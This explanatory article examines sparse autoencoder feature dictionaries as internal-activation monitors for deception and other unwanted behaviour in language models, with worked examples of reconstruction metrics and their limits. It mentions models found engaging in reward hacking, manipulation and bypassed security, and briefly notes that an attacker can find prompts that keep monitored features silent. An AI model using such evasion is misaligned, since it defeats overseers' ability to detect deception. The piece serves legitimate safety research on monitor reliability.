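# Sparse feature dictionaries as safety monitors: reconstruction error, dead and dense features, and missed behaviour

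## What a feature dictionary is and how it serves as a monitor

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features. In a language model, that state is a vector of a thousand or more numbers, most of them meaningless on their own. The SAE turns it into a few dozen active features that people can often label, such as legal language, street addresses or flattery. An SAE's full set of features is its feature dictionary. Some features are labelled as conduct that developers worry about, such as deception or harmful intent, and several groups have proposed using these features as alarms.

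Someone who reads only a model's output may be unable to tell an honest answer from a convincing lie. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, argues for monitoring a model's internals for this reason, because deceptive reasoning may be detectable in the computation even if it leaves no trace in the text. Whether it is also detectable in the features depends on how the dictionary is built and what the monitor uses from it.

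### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds one vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. Most work on SAEs takes this vector from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) fitted monitors to two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, whose activations have 1,152 and 2,560 entries.

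A model plainly distinguishes more than 2,560 things. The usual explanation joins two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions $\phi_i$:

$$x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ on this token. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are many more directions than dimensions. They cannot all be perpendicular, but a space of high dimension has room for a very large number of directions that are nearly so, and the overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

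A toy case shows how activations can represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and how those concepts can interfere. Suppose three concept directions lie 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional plane. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first and second concepts are both present with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Each concept then registers at half its true strength, and a detector that ignores anything below 0.6 misses both. Real activations have far more dimensions, and a real SAE learns its measurements from data, so the interference is milder but of the same kind.

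Both hypotheses are unproven. Barez and colleagues list representations that no single direction captures, such as concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also point out that dictionary methods can produce interpretable features even without superposition, so finding such features does not prove that the model uses it.

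### How the autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, the encoder turns the activation $x$, with $d$ entries, into a code $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is much larger than $d$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

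$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how strongly the activation matches one feature. The vectors $b$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ sets most of the measurements to zero. A feature is active, or fires, when its entry in the code is above zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. The width of the dictionary, $m$, is the number of features it contains; for Gemma 3, Mallagundla and Patel used 16,384 features per layer.

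Training adjusts the matrices and offsets on a large sample of activations, with the language model itself frozen, so as to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + S\big(f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. The second, $S$, penalizes using many features. Early SAEs penalized the sum of the feature strengths, which made the code understate features that were clearly present, because a weak reading incurred a smaller penalty than a strong one. Two later designs avoid this problem.

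A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest measurements and sets the rest to zero. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, spell out that negative measurements go to zero first. The loss then needs no price term, since the active budget is fixed in advance at $k$. A JumpReLU SAE gives every feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

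$$\sigma(z)_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and charges for the number of active features, $S = \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, where $\lambda$ sets the price. Here the active budget is an average, written $L_0$, and one token may use many more features than another.

The choice of rule affects what a monitor records. Suppose $k$ is 50 and a feature for deceit measures 3 on some token. If fifty other features measure more than 3 on that token, a TopK code records zero for deceit. JumpReLU records the 3 if it exceeds the deceit feature's own threshold, whatever the other features measure. BatchTopK, an intermediate design, limits the total number of nonzero entries across a whole batch of tokens during training. It normally switches to a single fixed threshold afterwards, so that a token's code does not depend on the other tokens in the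 batch.

Training favours features that lower the reconstruction error on the training text, within the limit on how many can be active at once. The loss has no term for safety or meaning. Some features never fire, so the working dictionary is smaller than its width suggests. After training, a person or an automated pipeline labels a feature by collecting the passages on which it fires most strongly and inferring what they have in common.

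### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor uses one labelled feature. Developers pick the feature whose label matches the behaviour, choose a threshold $\tau$, and flag a response if the feature's activation exceeds $\tau$ on any token. A large part of this method's appeal is that it needs no training examples of the behaviour. Nobody has a large, reliable collection of a model's own deceptions, for example.

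Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations. According to *Section 4b*, a web summary of that card, an automated pipeline identified SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), deception and distress. It periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training, flagged those in which a feature reached its 99th percentile, grouped them, and filtered the groups for worrying conduct. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion page, lists episodes of strategic manipulation and bypassed security among the findings. These findings show that the features can lead reviewers to such episodes, but they don't show how many the features missed, because the pipeline examined only flagged transcripts.

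A second approach is to train a classifier on many features at once. The interpretability company Goodfire built one for the Japanese internet company Rakuten, to remove names, addresses, telephone numbers and e-mail addresses from users' messages to its AI agents before any further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes running a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the message alongside the main model. An SAE encoder converts the small model's layer 12 activations into a code with 32,768 entries, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) assigns each token to one of four types of personal data or to none. The decoder is not used after the SAE is trained. Rakuten put the system into service, though the published account is the vendor's own. The system monitors the text of the user's message, and its features carry no information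 about what the main model is doing, so detecting deception by the main model would require reading that model's own activations.

Mallagundla and Patel's system, TopicScope, takes its features from Gemma, the model that is writing the text. It keeps 150 features from each of ten layers and feeds them, token by token, to a small network that assigns each token one of seven business topics. The network is trained on Gemma's features as Gemma reads, in one pass, finished conversations written by another model. Because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, the same network can then run while Gemma writes its own answers. Intent is much harder to classify than topic, but the same setup would apply.

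In the third approach, a reader, either a person or another model, looks at the most active features and judges from their labels what is happening. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, an SAE decomposes the activations behind each token of a harmful answer, and a second model inspects how the features influence one another. If features for explosives feed into features for a particular chemical, the second model halts the output and calls for a human. In practice the method has been used more for investigation than for live control. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, describes experiments with SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. A reader can notice behaviour that nobody thought to list beforehand. But with 50 features active per token, a thousand-token response yields 50,000 readings at a single layer, so the readings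 have to be filtered before anyone reviews them.

### Misses and false alarms

Any of these monitors can go wrong in two directions. A miss is a case in which the behaviour occurs and the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm is the reverse, an alarm without the behaviour. Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor catches:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{cases caught}}{\text{cases caught} + \text{misses}}$$

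Suppose 20 of 10,000 replies are deceptive, and the monitor flags 14 of them and 100 honest replies. It misses six deceptive replies, so its recall is 70 percent. Its false-alarm rate is only about 1 percent, but only about one in eight alarms is correct because honest replies are so much more common.

Developers can lower the alarm threshold to catch more cases, but this also produces more false alarms. If the monitor uses a single feature, no threshold at or above zero will catch a case where the activation rule has already set that feature to zero. The encoder therefore limits recall before anyone chooses a threshold.

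A system's score can also change considerably with how items are counted. Goodfire scored whole items, such as a complete address, and reported one figure for items whose boundaries the classifier matched exactly and another for items in which it marked at least half the tokens. Goodfire prioritised recall because any personal data the classifier misses goes on to further processing. The argument for prioritising recall is stronger for deception, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but a miss leaves no record. Barez and colleagues similarly note that interpretability tools in general give no error message when they stop working on some class of inputs.

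### Two senses of faithfulness

The monitor sits on a side branch. The language model computes its activation $x$ and passes $x$ itself to the next layer; the SAE receives a copy. Since

$$x = \hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})$$

the later layers work with both the part that the features rebuild and the part that they do not. A poor reconstruction leaves the model's behaviour exactly as it was. It does mean that some of what the model uses is outside the features' account of it, and if the sign of a deception lies mostly in that remainder, the model can act on it while the monitor has little or nothing to go on.

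Researchers often measure how much a dictionary loses by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$, letting the model run on, and measuring how its behaviour changes. If it hardly changes, they call the dictionary faithful. But a safety team wants to know whether a given feature fires when, and only when, the behaviour it is meant to detect occurs. This is also a kind of faithfulness, and a dictionary can have either kind without the other.

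How accurately a feature dictionary reconstructs a model's activations does not determine how well it works as a monitor. Suppose a customer-service model sometimes lies about refunds. One dictionary reconstructs its activations so well that the model gives the same replies, including the lies, when run on the reconstructions. But this dictionary encodes the difference between a lie and a mistake in the relative strengths of forty features related to money, dates and politeness. Its "deception" feature fires on stories about swindlers, so an alarm on that feature misses every lie. A second dictionary has a feature that fires on every lie and on nothing else, so an alarm on it catches every lie with no false alarms, even though the other features are so crude that the model produces gibberish when run on the reconstructions.

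The substitution score therefore doesn't establish whether an alarm will work. The first dictionary does preserve the information, and a suitable classifier might still extract it. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE with low reconstruction loss may not have captured the model's computation, and that later layers may not use a feature even if it has a coherent interpretation. An alarm can in principle rely on such an unused feature if it correlates with the behaviour, but there is then less reason to expect the correlation to hold on unfamiliar inputs.

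### The argument for trusting a single feature

Someone who relies on a single-feature alarm takes its silence as evidence that the behaviour is absent. Written out, the reasoning is as follows:

1. The reconstruction keeps the information in the activation that bears on the behaviour.
2. The dictionary contains a feature specific to the behaviour.
3. That feature fires whenever the behaviour occurs.
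4. Its label is right, so the feature that the developers watch is that very feature.
5. All this holds on new inputs as well as on those where the developers checked it.
6. Therefore, if the watched feature stays silent on a new input, the behaviour is absent.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 are enough to establish the conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 are included because premise 3 depends on them. A feature that is missing from the dictionary cannot fire, and no feature can respond to information that the encoder has discarded. The first two premises are also easier to test. Anyone can measure reconstruction error without examples of deception, while testing premise 3 requires real cases of deception that have been correctly identified by some other means. This is presumably why so much of the published evidence concerns reconstruction. That evidence is less conclusive than one would like because it does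 not directly test premise 3.

Premise 1 also assumes that the activation contains the information. If the model does the relevant computation at a later layer, or states a falsehood that it does not represent as false, even a perfect reconstruction of this layer contains nothing to detect.

The remaining premises can fail without any visible fault in the dictionary. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that studies the thousand features most relevant to malicious conduct, finds that none contributes to deception, and declares the model safer, when features with harmless descriptions are producing the deception. The team relied on the labels to decide which features to study. On new inputs, ordinary changes in language or subject may be enough to keep a feature from activating. An attacker who learns which features a monitor relies on can also search for prompts that leave them inactive.

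A classifier over many features requires weaker assumptions. It does not need a feature specific to the behaviour (premise 2), because it can combine many unspecific ones, such as the forty in the refund example. No single feature has to fire every time (premise 3), as long as the code as a whole differs when the behaviour occurs. The classifier learns from labelled examples, so it does not need labels on the features (premise 4).

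The monitor still needs premise 1, and information can be lost when features are selected as well as in the encoder. Mallagundla and Patel kept 150 features per layer. When they chose the features with the highest total activation, one type of detector on the larger Gemma reached a macro-F1 of 87.4 percent, a score that balances misses against false alarms and averages over the topics. The same detector reached 96.4 percent when they chose the features that best separated the topics. The dictionary was the same in both cases, so the lower score came from leaving out useful features.

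The classifier still depends on premise 5, probably more than before, since it can learn to rely on anything that happens to accompany the behaviour in its training examples. Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk into held-out responses. Their detectors had no category for such material and mostly labelled it general news. For one detector, the precision of that label, meaning the share of tokens given the label that belonged there, fell from 84 to 61 percent. To avoid premises 2 to 4, the classifier also needs labelled examples of the behaviour. The same examples could be used to train a linear probe on the raw activations, which doesn't depend on premise 1 either.

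## How much of the model's behaviour a reconstruction loses

Premise 1 is that the reconstruction keeps the information relevant to the behaviour. Researchers seldom test this for individual behaviours. They usually compute a score over a large sample of ordinary text. Some scores compare the reconstructed activation with the original, and others compare the model's predictions when it runs on each.

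### Squared error

The squared length of the error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, depends on the scale of the activations, which can differ by orders of magnitude from one layer to another. Researchers therefore divide it by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

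Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. A value of zero means a perfect reconstruction, and a value of one means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean (*Mind the Tail*, 2026).

A direction counts in this score according to how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the model makes any use of it. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular vectors of length one, and let the activation on some token be $3a + 0.5b$. Suppose $a$ stands for the topic of the conversation and $b$ for an intention to mislead the user. An SAE that rebuilds this activation as $3a$ makes an error of $0.5b$, whose share of the activation's squared length is

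$$\frac{0.5^2}{3^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{0.25}{9.25} \approx 2.7\%$$

The cosine similarity between the two vectors, another common score, is 0.986. Both numbers look excellent, but the reconstruction has lost the intention to mislead, which is still present in the model. If the SAE had returned $2.5a + 0.5b$ instead, it would have preserved $b$ in full with the same squared error.

Training can favour the first outcome. In a JumpReLU SAE, an extra active feature for $b$ would lower the squared error by 0.25 but add $\lambda$, the penalty per active feature, to the loss. If $\lambda$ is above 0.25, the SAE achieves a lower loss by leaving $b$ out.

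A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee sensible features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token and still have no structure.

### The loss after substitution

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which evaluates SAEs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, notes that variance-based scores don't measure how reconstruction error affects later computation in the model. Replacing the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at one layer shows those effects in the model's next-token predictions.

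The usual measure is the increase in cross-entropy loss when the reconstruction replaces the model's original activations. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, the loss on a token is one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and two bits if the probability was one quarter.

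The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Suppose the model assigns three candidate tokens probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, and the first is correct. With the reconstruction substituted, the probabilities become 50, 10 and 40 percent. The loss is one bit in both cases, so it does not increase, although the model would now produce the third candidate four times as often.

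Better predictions on some tokens can also offset worse predictions on others, so a change in average loss close to zero can't establish that the computation is intact. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that inserting SAEs into diffusion language models, which generate text by removing noise in stages, lowered the loss at some layers. A model that predicts better from the reconstruction than from its own activations is evidently not doing quite the same computation.

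Many papers convert the increase into a share of loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{recon}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $CE_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $CE_{\text{recon}}$ its loss on the reconstruction, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ its loss when every entry of the activation is set to zero. The trouble lies in that last baseline. In the residual stream, an all-zero activation wipes out everything the earlier layers computed, and the loss becomes enormous. Suppose the three losses are 3, 4 and 15 bits. The SAE recovers 11 of 12 bits, or 92 percent. If a gentler baseline, such as the mean activation, left the model with a loss of 6 bits, the same SAE would recover 2 of 3 bits, or 67 percent.

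Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI made this objection in 2024 and illustrated it with their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and took its activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, measured against the all-zero baseline. They preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss that GPT-4 has when running on the SAE's reconstruction. This was 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

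The two figures describe the same SAE, but they differ so much because a language model's loss falls slowly as its training compute grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The second figure is more worrying and probably fairer, though it is still an average over text and doesn't show which abilities suffered. It also dates from 2024 and applies to a model that others have long since overtaken.

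By 2026, the share of loss recovered had become too easy a test to distinguish between SAE designs. *C²R* (2026) compared several designs and found that all except the Matryoshka SAE recovered the full loss at the sparsity levels tested. The paper also reports a score based on KL divergence.

### Comparing whole predictions

KL divergence compares the two predictions over the whole vocabulary. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $v$, and $q(v)$ the probability after the substitution, then

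$$\text{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two predictions are identical, so changes on different tokens cannot cancel out. In the example with three candidates, where the loss did not change, the KL divergence is 0.6 bits.

Top-token agreement is a cruder measure: the share of positions at which both versions of the model rank the same token first. In the three-candidate example, the two versions agree on the top token despite a KL divergence of 0.6 bits. They can also disagree when the divergence is very small. If the two leading candidates have probabilities of 41 and 40 percent and the reconstruction swaps them, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 bits.

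For SAEs of one design, squared error, KL divergence and the increase in loss tend to move together. Gao and colleagues varied the width while keeping the number of active features, $k$, fixed, and found that squared error followed a clean power law with each of the other two measures. The relationship did not hold in some cases, such as when they changed $k$ after training.

An SAE with a better average KL divergence can also do worse on a particular task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2. One SAE in each pair used ordinary squared error, and the other used a method meant to preserve what simple decoders can extract from the activation. On 2,048 passages of web text, the SAEs trained with the new method had KL divergence about 1 to 2.6 percent lower than their partners. But they were 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points less accurate on 2,048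 prompts that test whether the model can tell who receives something in a sentence. (After "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to", the right continuation is "Mary".) The differences are small, but choosing by average KL divergence would have meant choosing the worse SAE for this task in all three pairs.

Some developers now include KL divergence in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe Google's open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. After the usual JumpReLU training, they fine-tuned a select few on

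$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha \beta\, \text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the KL term to the size of the reconstruction error, so that $\beta$ sets their relative weight; at $\beta = 1$ they count equally. This gives the SAE a reason to keep a small component like $b$ if the model's predictions depend on it. The reason is still weak for behaviour that seldom occurs in the training text, because the KL term is an average too.

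### SAE errors and random errors

Two reconstruction errors of the same size can affect a model's behaviour very differently, depending on their direction. According to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), Wes Gurnee found in March 2024 that SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2 Small's predictions much more than random points at the same distance from the original activation. He called the errors pathological. His result suggested that SAE errors systematically fall in directions that strongly affect the model's predictions.

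How worrying that is depends on what counts as a random error. Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. In an interim report on GPT-2, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that the model was much less sensitive to such uniform noise than to random directions built to match the mean and covariance of real activations. But their directions were also flawed, because each one ran from the current activation towards a different one, so a step along it partly erased the current activation.

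Lee and Heimersheim removed this flaw by using the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$. Under the linear representation hypothesis, this difference is a combination of concept directions and contains nothing specific to the current token. In a test on about two million tokens, they reproduced Gurnee's result against uniform noise. Against the new baseline, the KL divergence from SAE errors was generally similar, and almost the same at layer 6, but the comparison varied considerably between layers. Lee and Heimersheim leave this variation unexplained, and they warn that the mean KL divergence, their main measure, may oversimplify the results. Engels and colleagues summarize these replies by saying that the effect disappears, which is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make.

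The replies make it less likely that SAE errors are unusually damaging, but they offer only limited reassurance to anyone using an SAE as a monitor. If the error does about as much damage as a difference between real activations, it may well contain concepts that the model uses.

### A bound on the model's loss

Few studies measure the loss layer by layer in a model as large as Llama-3-8B. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) did so in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, as part of an attempt to certify SAEs that also covered GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. They sought an upper limit on the original model's loss, calculated using the SAE, that would be tight only if the SAE preserved the model's predictions.

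They began by running the model on calibration text from English web pages. For every token they kept the 64 strongest features, and they collected all the features that appeared at least once into a pool $G$. On fresh text, in samples of 32 tokens, they then compared three predictors: the original model $M$, the model running on its SAE reconstructions, $S \circ M$, and a restricted version $h_G$ whose reconstructions use only features in the pool. Writing $R$ for average loss, their bound is

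$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

The first term is the proxy risk, which is the restricted version's loss. The second is the reconstruction-loss gap, the average absolute difference between the losses of $M$ and $S \circ M$. In the third, $\eta$ is the support mismatch, the probability that a new sample requires a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses.

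The proof has two steps. First, on any sample, the loss of $M$ exceeds that of $S \circ M$ by at most their absolute difference, which averages to $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$. Second, $S \circ M$ and $h_G$ are identical unless the sample requires a feature outside the pool. Their losses then differ by at most $\Delta$, so the average difference is at most $\Delta\eta$.

Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Llama this makes $\Delta$ about 17 bits. Even a perfect prediction then has a loss of one bit, so the study's losses run higher than ordinary ones.

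At layer 30 of Llama's 32 layers, the proxy risk is 6.206 bits, the reconstruction-loss gap is 0.915 and the mismatch term is 0.049. With 10,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the allowance for sampling error adds about 0.75, which brings the upper bound on the original model's loss to 7.92 bits. The measured loss is 5.29 bits. The study also bounds the loss by measuring the model directly, which gives a tighter bound of 5.50 bits. The SAE-based bound is still useful because it shows how much each source of error contributes.

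The table gives the results for each layer tested. In HellaSwag, the model must pick the right ending for a passage from four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The HellaSwag scores are for the restricted version $h_G$, and the other columns are for $S \circ M$.

| Layer of the substitution | KL divergence (bits) | Top-token agreement | Loss (bits) | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
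| None (original model) | 0 | 100% | 5.29 | 63.4% |
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 27.3% |
| 8 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 15.15 | 25.2% |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 30.6% |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 40.3% |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 54.1% |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 7.84 | 56.2% |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 58.2% |

At layer 4, the reconstruction preserves almost nothing of the model's predictions. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would have a loss of 16.97 bits, only slightly more than the 15.72 in the table. Even at layer 30, the top token differs from the original model's a third of the time.

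Errors at early layers pass through more of the network, which might by itself explain the pattern. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested this by running the original and reconstructed activations through the next few layers and measuring the difference between the two runs after each layer. At layers 4 and 8, the difference was already noticeable at the start and grew severely within one or two layers. At layers 24 to 30, it started small and stayed nearly flat. The early reconstructions were therefore less accurate to begin with, and the model also amplified their errors more.

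The study counts a bound as informative if it falls below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits. A stricter version of the bound holds for every pool of the same size at once. Under that version, layer 20 meets the threshold with 450,000 samples. The threshold is still low, because the model running on that layer's reconstructions picks the original top token barely more than a third of the time. Layers 4 to 16 cannot meet it with any number of samples, because their measured terms alone add up to more than 16.97 bits.

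The Llama figures probably overstate how much the SAEs lose in normal use. Llama's SAEs normally keep 192 active features per token, but the study limited them to 64 to give all three models the same budget. At layer 30, the number of samples needed to reach the threshold fell from about 774,000 with 16 features to 61,000 with 32 and 1,000 with 128, the largest budget tried. A monitor that keeps the usual 192 features should lose less than the table suggests, though the study doesn't show how much less.

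The other models don't support a general rule that early layers are hard to reconstruct. For GPT-2 Small, the basic bound hardly changed between layers 0 and 10. Reconstruction at layer 6 raised its loss only from 7.19 to 7.39 bits and lowered its HellaSwag accuracy by one percentage point. For Gemma-2B, reconstruction at layer 12 raised loss from 5.94 to 6.41 bits and lowered accuracy by nine points. The models, SAEs and layers all differ, so these figures can't show that larger models are harder to reconstruct.

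### What an average can establish about rare behaviour

The support-mismatch term is the most relevant to monitoring for rare behaviour, because it measures how often samples use uncommon features. At Llama's layer 30, the pool of features seen in 0.28 million tokens of calibration text held 97.8 percent of the dictionary, but 24.7 percent of new samples used a feature outside it. With 2.24 million tokens, the pool held 99.7 percent and the mismatch fell to 0.3 percent. A safety team that inspected only the smaller pool would have missed at least one feature in about a quarter of new samples.

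This did not show up in the average loss. Over the same range of calibration sizes, the proxy risk stayed near 6.21 bits and the reconstruction-loss gap stayed near 0.92.

In a further test, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the larger calibration set but dropped every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in it. This removed about 17,400 features, 13 percent of the dictionary, and 88.5 percent of new samples then needed at least one feature outside the remaining set. The proxy risk rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. Each sample has 32 × 64 = 2,048 places for active features, and the removal changes only a few of them. The next-strongest features fill the gaps, and the model predicts ordinary text as well as before. But if a feature for deceit had been among those removed, an alarm based on it could never fire, and the average loss would not have revealed the problem.

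The bound does rise, from 7.9 to 22.9 bits, because it assigns the maximum loss of 17 bits to every sample with a mismatch. This greatly overestimates the damage, since the proxy risk shows that the usual damage is close to zero. $\eta$ also covers only features that the dictionary contains, so a concept with no feature in the dictionary never causes a mismatch.

A second calculation shows how thoroughly an average can bury a serious failure. Suppose a reconstruction costs the model 10 bits on one token in 100,000 and nothing anywhere else. Ten bits is a factor of 1,024, so a continuation that had a probability of 50 percent now has about 0.05 percent. If that token is where the model commits itself to a lie, the substitution has removed the lie. The average loss rises by

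$$\frac{10}{100{,}000} = 0.0001 \text{ bits}$$

Measuring such a change is hard. If the reconstruction's effect has a standard deviation of one bit across tokens, an average over 100 million independent tokens still has a standard error of 0.0001 bits. A team that detected the change could not tell from the average which tokens caused it.

The same arithmetic gives a general limit. Let $D$ be the average KL divergence over all tokens, and let the behaviour occur on a fraction $f$ of them. Because KL divergence is never negative, the average over just those tokens, $D_f$, satisfies

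$$D_f \le \frac{D}{f}$$

When $D = 0.01$ bits, the average over a behaviour that occupies a tenth of all tokens can be at most 0.1 bits, which is reassuring. For a behaviour on one token in 100,000, the limit is 1,000 bits, which is too high to rule anything out. Guaranteeing 0.1 bits for that behaviour would require $D$ to be no more than a millionth of a bit. The increase in cross-entropy loss doesn't set even this limit, because improvements on other tokens can offset the damage.

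A large average reconstruction-loss gap is more informative than a small one. At layer 4 of Llama, the gap averaged 10.42 bits, and no single sample can exceed about 17, so at least 45 percent of samples had a gap of 5 bits or more. Damage on that scale affects ordinary text as well as rare cases, which is a good reason to distrust a monitor built on the SAE's code. It doesn't quite prove that the monitor would fail. The SAE computes $\hat{x}$ from its code, so the code contains at least as much information as the reconstruction, and a classifier may be able to use information that the model's later layers mishandle.

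A wider dictionary usually improves average reconstruction, but it may not help with the tokens the SAE reconstructs worst. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on Gemma 2 9B and found that most of the tokens small SAEs reconstructed badly were also reconstructed badly by large ones. They also split the error into a part that is linearly predictable from the activation and a part that is not.

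The average over ordinary text can therefore be low even when the reconstruction completely loses a rare behaviour. The relevant quantity is $D_f$, and measuring it requires tokens on which the behaviour is known to occur. A team with such tokens can also run the alarm on them and count the misses directly.

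## What the reconstruction error contains

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct could be noise, which is irrelevant to safety monitoring. It could also include concepts that a wider dictionary would capture, or structure that no SAE can capture at any width.

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of SAEs of increasing width and found that a power law plus a constant fit best, so the curve levels off above zero. They suspected that activations have a component whose structure is too dense for a short list of features to represent, the simplest case being Gaussian noise. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that supports this. The error fell with width at an exponent of about −0.04 on pure Gaussian data, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 Small activations of the same dimension. Leaving the constant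 aside, doubling the width cuts the error by about 3 percent on the noise and 16 percent on the activations.

### Three sources of error

Engels and colleagues put the candidates into one equation. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of $n$ concept directions plus a dense remainder, and an SAE of width $m$ has learned imperfect copies of the $m$ most common directions, marked here with hats. Its error is then

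$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} \alpha_i \phi_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense structure}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(\alpha_i \phi_i - \hat{\alpha}_i \hat{\phi}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

The introduced error comes from flaws in features that the dictionary does have, such as a direction that is slightly wrong or a feature that stays at zero when its concept is present.

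Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so these terms can't be measured directly. Engels and his co-authors instead asked how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation. A small example shows why this might separate the terms. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the activation be $sa + tb$. If the dictionary has a feature for $a$ but none for $b$, the error is $tb$, and projecting the activation onto $b$ predicts it perfectly. If the dictionary also has a feature for $b$ with a threshold of 1, the error is $tb$ when $t$ is below 1 and zero when $t$ is above 1, and no linear map can reproduce that jump.

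### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used 329 open SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 and scored them on the rest.

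A linear probe predicted the squared length of the reconstruction error from the activation and explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variance. The fit was weaker in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the length of the activation or the number of active features, did much worse beyond the early layers.

Next they predicted the error vector itself, by finding the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$ comes closest to $x - \hat{x}$. This splits the error in two:

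$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x}) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

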